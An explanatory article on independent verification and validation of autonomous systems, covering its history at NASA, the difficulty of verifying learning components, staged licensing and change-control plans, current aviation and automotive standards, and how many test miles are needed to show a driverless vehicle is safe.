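# Independent verification and validation of autonomous systems

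## What does independent verification and validation mean?

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) means having a system checked by people who did not build it. Engineers developed the practice for military and space software, where a single software error can destroy a rocket. Developers of self-driving vehicles, aircraft, robots and software agents now make safety claims that need the same kind of check. For example, a company might claim that its driverless vehicle always stops within the distance it can see.

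Verification is checking whether a system meets its stated requirements. Here the assessor, a person or body outside the developer's design team, does the checking and judges the safety claim. The assessor first needs the claim in measurable form. For example, if the claim is that a vehicle stops within the distance it can see, "the distance it can see" might become the distance at which its sensors reliably detect an obstacle in its lane, and "stops" might mean that its speed reaches zero before it has covered that distance. The assessor can then calculate the stopping distance from speed, reaction delay and braking strength, and compare it with the detection distance at every speed the software permits. Runs on a test track show whether the real vehicle matches the calculation.

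Validation is checking whether those requirements, and the system built to them, serve the real need in the real setting. A vehicle would pass verification but fail validation in each of the following three cases. On a single-track lane, the requirement is too weak because two cars that meet head-on must each stop within roughly half the distance between them. A vehicle that meets the requirement can also hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van a few metres ahead, on a road that was clear a moment earlier. Finally, a vehicle that never leaves the garage meets the requirement but is useless.

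Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V In Upstream Software Development Processes*, gives the usual short definitions, in which validation checks whether we are building the correct system and verification checks whether we are building it correctly. He regards verification as fairly objective if the documents are precise enough, while validation depends on judgement about what people need. Software that passes every test against its requirements can still be defective if the requirements were wrong. Changes to requirements can also fail to reach the code. Easterbrook attributes the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, with a payload worth $500 million, mainly to requirements that had changed since Ariane 4 but had not reached every part of the design.

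Verification and validation overlap in practice. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traces verification to the Latin for truth and validation to the Latin for being worth something, but observes that working engineers no longer try to keep the two activities apart. *IVV 09-1* (2023), the technical framework for NASA's own assessors, reproduces two definitions of validation from the engineering standard IEEE 1012. Under the first, validation means checking that a system satisfies its specified requirements, which is close to what most people mean by verification. Under the second, it means checking that the system solves the right problem and meets users' needs. Anyone who reads that a system "has been validated" therefore has to find out what it was validated against.

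### The working vocabulary

An autonomous system chooses its own actions towards a goal, with little human intervention, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. For example, a delivery drone might receive an address and work out its own route. This definition follows *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper from a working group at the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. The group acknowledges that the field has no universally agreed definition of autonomy.

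Leahy and colleagues separate autonomy from automation with the example of a robot in an assembly plant. The robot may work without help, even intelligently, but they class it as automated because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. Intelligence does not determine the classification, since even a fairly simple machine counts as autonomous if it makes its own decisions in a complex environment. By this test, the same robot arm could be automated in a factory and autonomous in a kitchen, where it has to decide how to respond to unpredictable events, such as a cat getting in its way.

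A learning component is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. The driverless vehicle's pedestrian detector is probably one, trained on labelled images. The software that turns a braking command into pressure on the discs may contain no learning. Developers can freeze a learning component before use or let it keep changing during use. Leahy and colleagues point out that changes during use may weaken or invalidate the original verification.

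A safety constraint is a condition the system must never violate, stated precisely enough for someone to check it. "Drive carefully" is too vague to qualify. A better example, from Leahy and colleagues, is "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To meet this constraint, the sensors and their software have to detect a pedestrian, the planning software has to choose to stop, and the brakes have to carry out that choice. An assessor may be able to verify each part alone and still have trouble showing that together they satisfy the constraint, because engineers describe sensor signals, decisions and brake forces in different terms.

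Some safety requirements are rates instead of constraints. The same paper gives the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways, which no single journey can satisfy or violate. Engineers break such a target down into reliability figures for the sensors, brakes and control system that together achieve the overall rate. They then verify the parts, but the breakdown also needs checking.

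The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from the car industry, whose definition includes weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. A developer might limit the example vehicle to dry, paved roads in daylight, below a stated speed. The word "always" in the stopping claim then means "always inside that domain", so the claim does not cover a wet road at night. Roads are fairly orderly, and Leahy and colleagues expect that developers of household robots, for instance, will have to describe conditions that vary in quite different ways.

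A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the vehicle, the main claim would be the stopping claim together with its operational design domain. Narrower claims would support it: the sensors detect obstacles out to a certain range, the computer reacts within a certain time, and the brakes deliver a certain deceleration. Each of these needs its own evidence. The case must also include an argument that the narrower claims together establish the main one, and assessors often spend as much effort on that argument as on the measurements.

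### How independent checking became a separate discipline

*Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989) traces independent verification and validation to the loss of a Mariner spacecraft, whose Atlas booster steered by the wrong radar data because of a programming error. It dates the loss to 1961 and attributes the error to a misused hyphen. According to NASA, however, Mariner 1 lifted off for Venus on 22 July 1962 and veered off course because of a guidance antenna fault and a missing bar over the letter R in an equation. The safety officer ordered its destruction after 294.5 seconds. Wallace and Fujii report that the Air Force then required independent review of the guidance equations and software for all its mission-critical space launches.

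From there the practice spread through the armed services and into civilian industries with similar concerns. Wallace and Fujii list a 1970 Air Force regulation for the software of nuclear weapon systems, a 1982 standard for computers in the safety systems of nuclear power stations, and the 1986 first edition of IEEE 1012, which set uniform minimum requirements for verification and validation plans. By the early 1990s most critical Defense Department projects had independent checks, according to the National Research Council, which advises the United States government on science and engineering.

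NASA adopted independent verification and validation later, as a result of the Challenger accident. The space shuttle broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. Software played no part in the accident, but the presidential commission that investigated it asked for an outside audit of NASA's risk assessment, and the auditors also looked at software. In January 1988 they reported that IBM, the contractor that wrote the shuttle's software, was also responsible for the "independent" verification and validation of that software, with some checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center. A House of Representatives committee raised the same concern in March. In May 1988 NASA gave the job to another company, Intermetrics, which started with 40 people.

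Within a few years the shuttle office planned to drop the contract, which by then paid for 24 people and cost $3.2 million a year. The shuttle's flight software as a whole cost well over $100 million a year. The office considered its ordinary checks mature enough to make independent ones unnecessary. In July 1992 a National Research Council committee advised against the cut. The independent contractors had by then written or prompted 37 error reports, and 12 concerned errors of the most serious grade, which could have led to the loss of the shuttle or its crew. One could have shut down all the main engines. The developers' own process had missed these errors.

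NASA graded errors by their worst possible consequence, regardless of likelihood, so the 12 reports describe ways to lose a shuttle but not how probable each was. IBM and other contractors also objected that the evidence did not support the committee's criticism of their parts of the work. The committee replied that it had judged the process as a whole, and it stood by its conclusion.

By then NASA had begun building a permanent facility for the work in Fairmont, West Virginia. SpaceNews reports that Congress provided $12.4 million in 1991 and that Robert Byrd, the West Virginia senator who chaired the Appropriations Committee, strongly influenced the choice of town. NASA says the building opened in October 1993. Its staff began work on the International Space Station, their first documented assignment, the following January, and on the shuttle in 1997. A rule in NASA's *SWE-141* now requires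 independent verification and validation for human spaceflight projects, projects costing more than $1 billion, and some smaller high-priority missions. The facility has also worked on autonomous systems. NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is*, a staff profile from August 2026, mentions a safety assessment of Terrain Relative Navigation, which uses images of the ground to guide a spacecraft to a landing.

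In independent verification and validation, "independent" refers to who does the checking (technical independence), who directs it (managerial independence) and who controls the budget (financial independence).

### NASA's three questions

NASA instructs its assessors to consider throughout an analysis whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, whether it will refrain from doing what it is not supposed to do, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. The first two questions are older than the Fairmont facility. Wallace and Fujii had listed, among the aims of verification and validation, that software should perform its intended functions correctly and perform no unintended ones. NASA's current wording is slightly softer than that of its 2008 *IV&V Services*, which used the phrase "exactly as intended".

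For the driverless vehicle, the first question is whether it brakes in time for an obstacle at the limit of its sensors' range. The second is whether it avoids braking when the road is clear. A vehicle that stops suddenly on a motorway because of a shadow has met its stopping-distance requirement but may still cause a crash behind it. The third is whether it responds properly to a wet road, a dirty camera or a failing brake pump. The developer has to specify the proper response in advance, because the vehicle may not be able to stop as usual.

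Easterbrook describes an example of work on the third question from the space station. A controller on the station's main data line watched for communication errors and, if they persisted, could start one of several recovery actions, depending on the circumstances. The developer had written the rules for this in English sentences full of "and" and "or". The independent analysts could not interpret them with confidence, so they rewrote them as a logic table and checked it with a software tool. The rules would be inconsistent if some combination of conditions called for two different recovery actions, and incomplete if some combination of failures had no recovery action. Without running any flight software, the analysts found a significant number of inconsistencies. The rules worked only if the software applied them in the order listed, and the document did not specify that order as a requirement.

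### The evidence an assessor may receive

| Evidence | What it can show | For the stopping claim |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A requirement holds in every case that a mathematical model covers | At every permitted speed, the calculated stopping distance is shorter than the sensor range |
| Tests | The real system behaved properly in the cases that someone tried | Track runs towards a dummy pedestrian |
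| Simulation | The software copes with a great many situations, including dangerous ones, as far as the simulator resembles the world | Thousands of virtual children running into the road |
| Field data | How often things went wrong in actual use, under the conditions the system met | Collisions and emergency stops per million hours of driving |
| Process records | Whether the developer followed its own procedures and the relevant standards | Review minutes and change logs for the braking software |

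A proof usually concerns a model of the system, because the system itself is too complicated. Leahy and colleagues describe how engineers reduce the system to the features that matter for a requirement, then prove that this model meets it. The result applies to the real vehicle only if the model kept the right features. Field data avoid this problem, but to collect enough hours to establish a rate such as one accident per million hours, a company would have to run an unverified system on public roads for a long time.

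Process records are the most indirect of the five, since a team can follow every procedure and still write faulty software. The National Research Council warned that checking the process alone does not guarantee a good product. It also found an exhaustive review of the product too costly, so most assessors check both the process and the product.

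## Why is a system that learns hard to verify?

Assessors developed their methods for software that people write as rules, where an engineer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. A learning component has no such lines, which leads to four difficulties. Nobody can write a complete specification of the task. Code review and measures of test coverage reveal little about the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The component's behaviour depends on training data that may not match the conditions where it is used. A change to the model can also invalidate evidence that the assessor already has.

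### Missing specifications

The stopping claim is easy to state precisely, but to meet it, some part of the vehicle has to recognise pedestrians, and nobody has a rule that separates all images of pedestrians from all other images. Such a rule would have to count a person on crutches and a child in a dinosaur costume as pedestrians, but not a life-size figure on a poster.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that developers turn to machine learning partly because they cannot program some functions by hand. The researchers think engineers can, with effort, make ordinary software extremely reliable because it has a specification, but that they are unlikely to achieve this with learned models, which have no specification.

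When developers have no rule that defines a concept such as "pedestrian", they define it with a set of labelled images, under the slogan "data is the new specification". The definition doesn't cover cases that are missing from the images. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, conclude that the training data also need verification and validation. Someone has to check that the images represent what the system will meet in operation, and that the labels are correct and complete. The people who label the images may also disagree. If half of them would call a blurred shape a pedestrian and half would not, training cannot produce a detector that all of them consider correct.

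An assessor can still set a maximum error rate for the detector, and Bensalem and colleagues regard this as fairly straightforward. They expect more trouble with components that learn to control something, because engineers have to translate the requirement into rewards for training. For example, a braking component rewarded for a smooth ride might learn to brake too late.

Requirements become harder to write as a system makes a wider range of decisions. Leahy and colleagues observe that we expect human decision-makers to act "reasonably", but that it is very hard to write requirements that capture what people find obviously reasonable in a given situation. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three expert workshops, calls the lack of clear and usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

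Judging behaviour afterwards is often easier than specifying it in advance. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) build on this in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US Defense Department. They propose "normative oracles", which score a system's observed behaviour against an outside standard of what is desirable. Choosing a good path across rough ground may be difficult, but an oracle can easily detect that a vehicle got stuck. Similarly, an assessor doesn't need to define a pedestrian to fail a test run in which the vehicle hits a dummy, though these scores cover only the situations tested.

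### Weights instead of code

An assessor reviewing ordinary braking software can read a rule such as "if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, brake" and compare it with the requirement. A pedestrian detector is usually a neural network, whose code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The detector's behaviour depends on its weights, and there are often millions of them. A reviewer could confirm that every line of the code is correct and still not know which pedestrians the detector misses.

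Haugh and colleagues compare the result of training to an intuition or a hunch, with no procedural logic to trace. They note that a list of the weights in one layer is far from a useful statement such as "the system seems to be recognizing cats by their ears and coloration". This makes failures harder to diagnose. If a vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian, the assessor has to find out whether it failed to perceive the pedestrian, misjudged the situation or chose the wrong action. The underlying cause could be a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm or bad training data.

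Coverage measures are also much less meaningful for a system that learns. One such measure, statement coverage, is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run at least once. In software written as rules, a gap is informative. If no test has run the lines that handle a failed brake pump, nobody knows whether they work. In a typical neural network, a single image passes through nearly all the code, so one test can bring statement coverage close to 100%.

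Researchers have therefore designed substitutes, such as the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate. Bensalem and colleagues object that a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning, so these measures may have no relation to the property under test. A set of images could activate every neuron in the detector without including anyone in a wheelchair. Mathematical proofs avoid the need to choose test cases, but the available methods handle only small networks or small changes to the input.

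### Data and the place of use

Even a carefully measured error rate belongs to a particular mix of conditions. Bensalem and colleagues express this in a formula for the error of a trained network:

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the correct one, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. O(x), which engineers call the operational profile, is the probability that the system will meet x in use. G is the probability that the network gives a wrong answer on an input drawn from actual use.

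Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians in daylight and 10% at dusk. If 95% of the test images show daylight and 5% show dusk, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. A delivery company then runs the vehicle through a northern winter, when half of its encounters with pedestrians happen at dusk. The miss rate rises to 5.5%, nearly four times as high, although the detector has not changed. The assessor can calculate this effect only for conditions that someone thought to measure separately.

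A component's performance can also drop when engineers install it in the complete system. *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the final presentation of a study for the European Space Agency, describes a simulated planetary rover that photographs the ground and reports unusual objects. The detector's specified detection probability was 0.80. The team then ran the whole simulated rover through 108 scenarios, which combined two routes, three times of day, six object positions and three object types. The rover detected the object in 60 of them, a rate of 0.55, compared with about 86 at the specified rate. The team attributed the difference to uncertainties and inaccuracies that emerge at the system level.

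False alarms were rarer than the specification assumed, at 5 in 132 images (a rate of 0.04, against the assumed 0.16). The team treated this figure with caution because the simulated terrain was only a three-by-three grid. They thought a more sensitive detector setting would probably find more objects but also cause more false alarms.

### Frozen models, releases and learning in use

The rover team also suggested retraining the detector on the images it had got wrong. This is sensible, but the 108 runs would not have tested the retrained detector. Retraining can alter all the weights at once, so behaviour may change in cases that nobody meant to affect. A retrained pedestrian detector might find more people at dusk and have a better average score, but begin to miss people under umbrellas.

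How much this matters depends on when the weights can change:

- **Frozen model.** The developer fixes the weights before approval and leaves them alone. The assessor's evidence continues to describe the right model, although the surroundings may drift away from the test data, for instance when electric scooters become common.
- **Model updated in releases.** The developer replaces one frozen model with another from time to time. The assessor can examine each version before it goes into vehicles.
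- **Model that learns in use.** The weights change during operation. A thousand vehicles that learn separately could become a thousand different systems, and the assessor has no final version to examine. Haugh and colleagues note that testers have traditionally judged a system as it is today, whereas here they must also predict what it might become.

The training method does not determine whether a model keeps learning after it is installed. A developer may train a braking component by trial and error in a simulator, then freeze it before installing it.

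When a developer releases a new version, the assessor can keep some of the evidence from the old one. If the company has replaced only the pedestrian detector in the example vehicle, the evidence divides roughly as follows.

| Evidence | What the assessor can keep | What needs repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Results about unchanged parts, such as the brake controller, if their assumptions still hold | Any proof that relied on the old detector's behaviour |
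| Tests | Measured braking distances, if the brakes, tyres and vehicle weight are the same | Measurements of detection range, and track runs with the whole vehicle |
| Simulation | The simulator and the library of situations | The runs themselves |
| Field data | Past incidents, as new test cases, and knowledge of the conditions on the road | The accident rate, since the test mileage belongs to the old version |
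| Process records | The developer's general procedures | Records of the new data, labels and training |

In regression testing, engineers repeat earlier tests to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. With a learning component, the developer must not have trained the new version on the test cases. If the developer retrains a detector on the images it got wrong, a perfect score on those images shows that it has learned them, but not that it will cope with similar ones.

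Changing one part of the vehicle can also mean retesting others. The planning software may have settings that suit the old detector's typical errors, so it needs fresh tests with the new detector even if nobody has edited it. Tate and colleagues wanted a theory of how evidence about parts combines into evidence about a whole system, which would show how much work a change requires. In 2016 they found few concrete methods for this, even in safety research, which was ahead of research on other kinds of dependability.

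### Licensing in stages

Tate and colleagues proposed licensing autonomous systems somewhat like human drivers. A driving licence covers certain vehicles and uses, and it requires enough evidence for that purpose, but not proof that the driver will never make a mistake. An autonomous system would similarly be licensed for specified missions in specified surroundings.

The process begins with an explicit claim, such as "the drone will not crash into obstacles", and the conditions in which it must hold. The developer then collects evidence from design proofs, tests, comparisons of actual and intended behaviour, and the system's operating history in similar conditions. A written argument connects the evidence to the claim. If the authority finds the case convincing, it grants a licence for those conditions only. Experience in service then adds evidence that can support a wider licence.

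Their main example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong wind pushes it off course and also makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate, which raises the risk of a collision near trees, buildings or power lines. The first licence might therefore cover light winds over flat ground. Later ones could cover either stronger winds or ground with obstacles, but not both. The authority would license the drone for general use only after that.

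If the drone learns in service, testers repeat the checks at intervals or after particular events. The drone could be recalled if its decisions increasingly differ from the intended behaviour. The new tests might justify widening or narrowing its licence, and if the licence is narrowed, the operator may be able to return the drone to its original state. Tate and colleagues conclude that testing such a system may never end.

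Staged licensing limits the harm an unproven system can do while evidence accumulates, and it lets the system start useful work before it is ready for everything. But success in easy conditions may reveal little about how the system will perform in harder ones. A thousand calm flights do not show how the drone handles a gust beside a building. The comparison with drivers is also imperfect, because an examiner can rely on a person's ordinary good sense in situations the driving test leaves out. Tate and colleagues themselves judged that the methods of 2016 were not enough to support putting learning systems into service.

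### Change plans agreed in advance

A regulator can also approve a procedure for future changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress explicitly authorized these plans in December 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on them for devices that use artificial intelligence.

The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. For example, the maker of software that finds nodules in lung scans might want to retrain it for images from another brand of scanner. The plan also sets out the protocol for those changes: where the new data will come from, how retraining will work, which tests the new version must pass and how it will reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer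 will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol and the new version passes the tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The device must keep its intended use, so the maker of the lung software could not use the plan to turn it into a tool for diagnosing broken bones. The guidance covers changes the software makes automatically as well as those staff install, so it leaves some room for the software to learn while in use.

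A similar plan for the driverless vehicle might allow retraining on images taken at dusk, provided the detection range does not shrink in any listed type of weather or light. This would be quicker than a full assessment of every release. However, the tests can only catch side effects that someone foresaw when writing the plan, and the list might not include people under umbrellas. The regulator also judges the plan in advance, and the developer then judges each version against it, so later versions may reach the road without any outside check.

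### Regenerating the safety case

The safety case must be updated to reflect the results, whoever checks the new version. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research finding that engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors. They built software that automatically rewrites part of a safety case's argument, and tried it on a hypothetical robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store.

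The engineers first make a mathematical model of the robot and list the properties to check. One property is that the robot must always stop at critical radiation levels, and another is the probability that it enters a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list, the software runs PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities from the model. The software then extracts the results and generates a new argument, in which each property is a separate claim with its formal statement and result attached. Engineers still have to link the results of a second verification tool by hand.

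Abeywickrama and colleagues also plan to update the argument after the robot enters service. Each claim would carry labels that record, for example, which assumption needs monitoring and how much it would cost to replace the evidence. If the robot's surroundings violated an assumption, the software would reopen the claim. After an update to the robot, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Computers could repeat the less demanding analyses, while people handled the difficult or high-stakes ones. So far the team has built only the pre-deployment part, and they leave learning components to future work.

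Automatic regeneration prevents copying mistakes and keeps the argument consistent with the latest calculation, but it does not check whether the model still matches the machine. For example, a model of the driverless vehicle might contain a single number for the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian. If the company retrains the detector and nobody measures that probability again, the software will regenerate the argument from an outdated number.

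### Systems that check themselves

If a system changes during operation, one appealing option is to have it check itself. In 2018, Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed a modest version of this in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, in which the system detects that it has left, or is about to leave, the limits within which a regulator certified it. The system would contain a description of its own parts and another of its certified limits, and would compare the two as it runs.

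In one example from Fisher and colleagues, a drone must report its status to the ground at least once a second. If its antenna is damaged, a runtime monitor detects that the drone can no longer meet this requirement and alerts the decision-making software. That software might find that the antenna can still transmit but not receive, in which case the flight can continue. If no remedy exists, the drone might have to make an emergency landing. Fisher and colleagues did not expect the system to certify itself again after a change.

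The approach depends on a description of how each part should behave. If a sensor normally reports 20 times a second and drops to 10, the fault is easy to detect. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that faults are often harder to detect when reports arrive on time but contain wrong data. A pedestrian detector that has stopped recognising people under umbrellas would fail this way, and because no complete specification of its task exists, the system has little to check the detector's output against.

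Leahy and colleagues take the idea further and want an autonomous system to work out how far a change in itself or its surroundings has weakened its original verification, and to warn its users. More ambitiously, a "self-reverifying" system would run new simulations or tests on itself and update its own verification. But they also point out that someone would then have to verify the part that does the re-verifying.

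Tate and colleagues describe a built-in check that caused problems on the Boeing 787. Engineers had a test for whether packets of transponder data were correctly aligned, and they built it into the software that handled misaligned packets. The engineers set no standard for how the new handler should behave and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

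The objection is weaker if the checking part is simple and does not learn, because an outside assessor could then verify it once and rely on it while the rest of the system changes. Such a part can enforce clearly defined limits, but it could hardly check whether a retrained detector still recognises pedestrians. If the checking part needs learning components to do that, the original difficulties return.

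### Aviation and automotive guidance in late 2026

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the European Union's AI Act applies to motor vehicles and civil aviation only to a limited extent and relies on each sector's laws to add requirements for artificial intelligence. The Act therefore does not settle how developers of aircraft and cars should handle learning components.

In aviation, those requirements are still being prepared. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on artificial intelligence in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded to them in September. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will adapt these standards to particular areas of aviation.

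EASA also publishes a concept paper with more detailed guidance. The 2021 and 2024 editions covered only models that the developer freezes before approval. The June 2026 edition added reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and a category of "advanced automation" that includes operations with no human user present. AVweb's account of these additions does not mention systems that keep learning while in use. Reinforcement learning does not imply this, since a developer can still freeze the model after training.

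Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. Their committees, G-34 and WG-114, first compared existing aviation standards with the way developers build learning components, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments from 1 August 2025 on a draft. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave June 2026 as the publication target, while a EUROCAE document list gave 31 December 2026. The standard still appears to be a draft. Committee members have described its first edition as limited to models that developers train before installation, which would exclude learning in use.

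In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers road-vehicle components that use artificial intelligence. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It supplements two existing standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as built but fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements, training data, testing, assurance arguments and measures during operation. Its public summary does not state whether a component may go on learning in use. A manufacturer that wanted to allow this would have to show that the safety argument still holds after each change, including changes that no assessor has seen.

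## How much testing shows that a system is safe?

If a driverless vehicle stops in time in 300 track runs in a row, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 run in 100 under the same conditions. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 runs, the assessor needs about 30,000 runs in a row without a failure. Fatal crashes are so rare that a comparable test on public roads would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles.

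### A test without failures

Let p be the probability of a failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent of each other, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A vehicle that fails too often may still finish a test by luck, so the assessor makes the test long enough that this would rarely happen. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, the assessor chooses n so that a vehicle with failure rate p would finish without a failure with probability 1 − C:

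e^(−pn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test needs about 3/p miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 vehicles and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

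The 95% means that a vehicle exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of finishing the test without a death. It does not mean that the vehicle has a 95% probability of being safer than people. The required distance also depends on the confidence level the assessor requires. The formula gives 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, and 422 million miles at 99%.

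### Failures and improvements

A single death during the test would not prove that the vehicle is worse than a human driver, but the assessor would need more miles to reach the same conclusion. The required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million with one death and about 578 million with two.

Driving 275 million miles without a death supports the claim that the vehicle's death rate is below the human rate, but it does not measure the rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

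A developer may instead want to show that its vehicle is better by some definite amount. If h is the human rate and v is the vehicle's true rate, the necessary distance is approximately

n = v × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − v))²

Using 1.645 limits the risk of declaring the vehicle better when it isn't to 5%, and using 0.842 limits the risk of overlooking a real improvement to 20%. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the required test distance. A vehicle with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need 11 billion miles of testing to show the improvement, and one with 5% fewer would need 215 billion.

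The distances are much shorter for more common events:

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

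Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic because the calculation treats the human rate as a known constant. That rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.34 for 2022. Using the 2022 rate shortens the required failure-free test to 224 million miles without any change in the vehicle's safety.

### The older argument about software

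Aircraft engineers had met the same problem. Regulators commonly want a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of such software.

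Butler and Finelli examined two apparent shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling number of failures as programmers fix errors, but Butler and Finelli showed that this still takes too much testing. The other shortcut is redundancy, such as using two separately written braking programs. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But two teams may make the same mistake. To confirm that the programs fail independently, an assessor would have to watch for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the combined system directly.

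Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different method. If an assessor starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of s further hours without one is t/(t + s). After a million hours without a failure, the probability of another million is therefore only 1 in 2, and the probability of another billion is about 1 in 1,000. In another paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

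Demonstrating modest levels of reliability can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) accepts that measuring reliability will not be practical for every system, but argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case. He warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk that measurement would have revealed.

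All of these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same during and after the test. For this to hold, conditions must stay constant, and the test miles must represent the miles the vehicle will drive in service. For example, 275 million miles on wide streets in Arizona provide little evidence about safety on narrow streets in Boston. The vehicle must also stay the same, because an update can invalidate earlier evidence, as the previous section explained. Driving more miles under the wrong conditions does not correct any of these problems.

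### Using what the assessor already knows

The failure-free formula leaves out everything the assessor knew before the test, such as a proof about the brake controller. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates these probabilities using the test results. In practice, hardly anyone could justify a complete prior.

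*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to driverless vehicles. In this method, the assessor states only a partial belief before the test, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. The method came from work on systems such as nuclear protection software, and every published version for those systems assumed a test without failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to tests in which some failures occur, as they will on public roads.

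Suppose that before any road test the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The most pessimistic prior that fits this belief places 90% of the probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. After n miles without a death, the odds that the vehicle is safer than human drivers are

9 × e^(0.9pn)

where p is again the human rate. The odds reach 19 to 1, which corresponds to 95%, after about 76 million miles. If the assessor begins with only 50% confidence, the starting odds are 1 instead of 9 and the test takes about 300 million miles. That is longer than the original 275 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because here the 95% really is a probability that the vehicle is safer.

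The reduction in testing therefore depends on a strong belief that road tests have not yet confirmed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that the method could make the test feasible if the assessor already has fairly high confidence. Proofs and process records may support that confidence, but they are hard to turn into a number such as 90%. An assessor who starts with too much confidence will stop the test too early.

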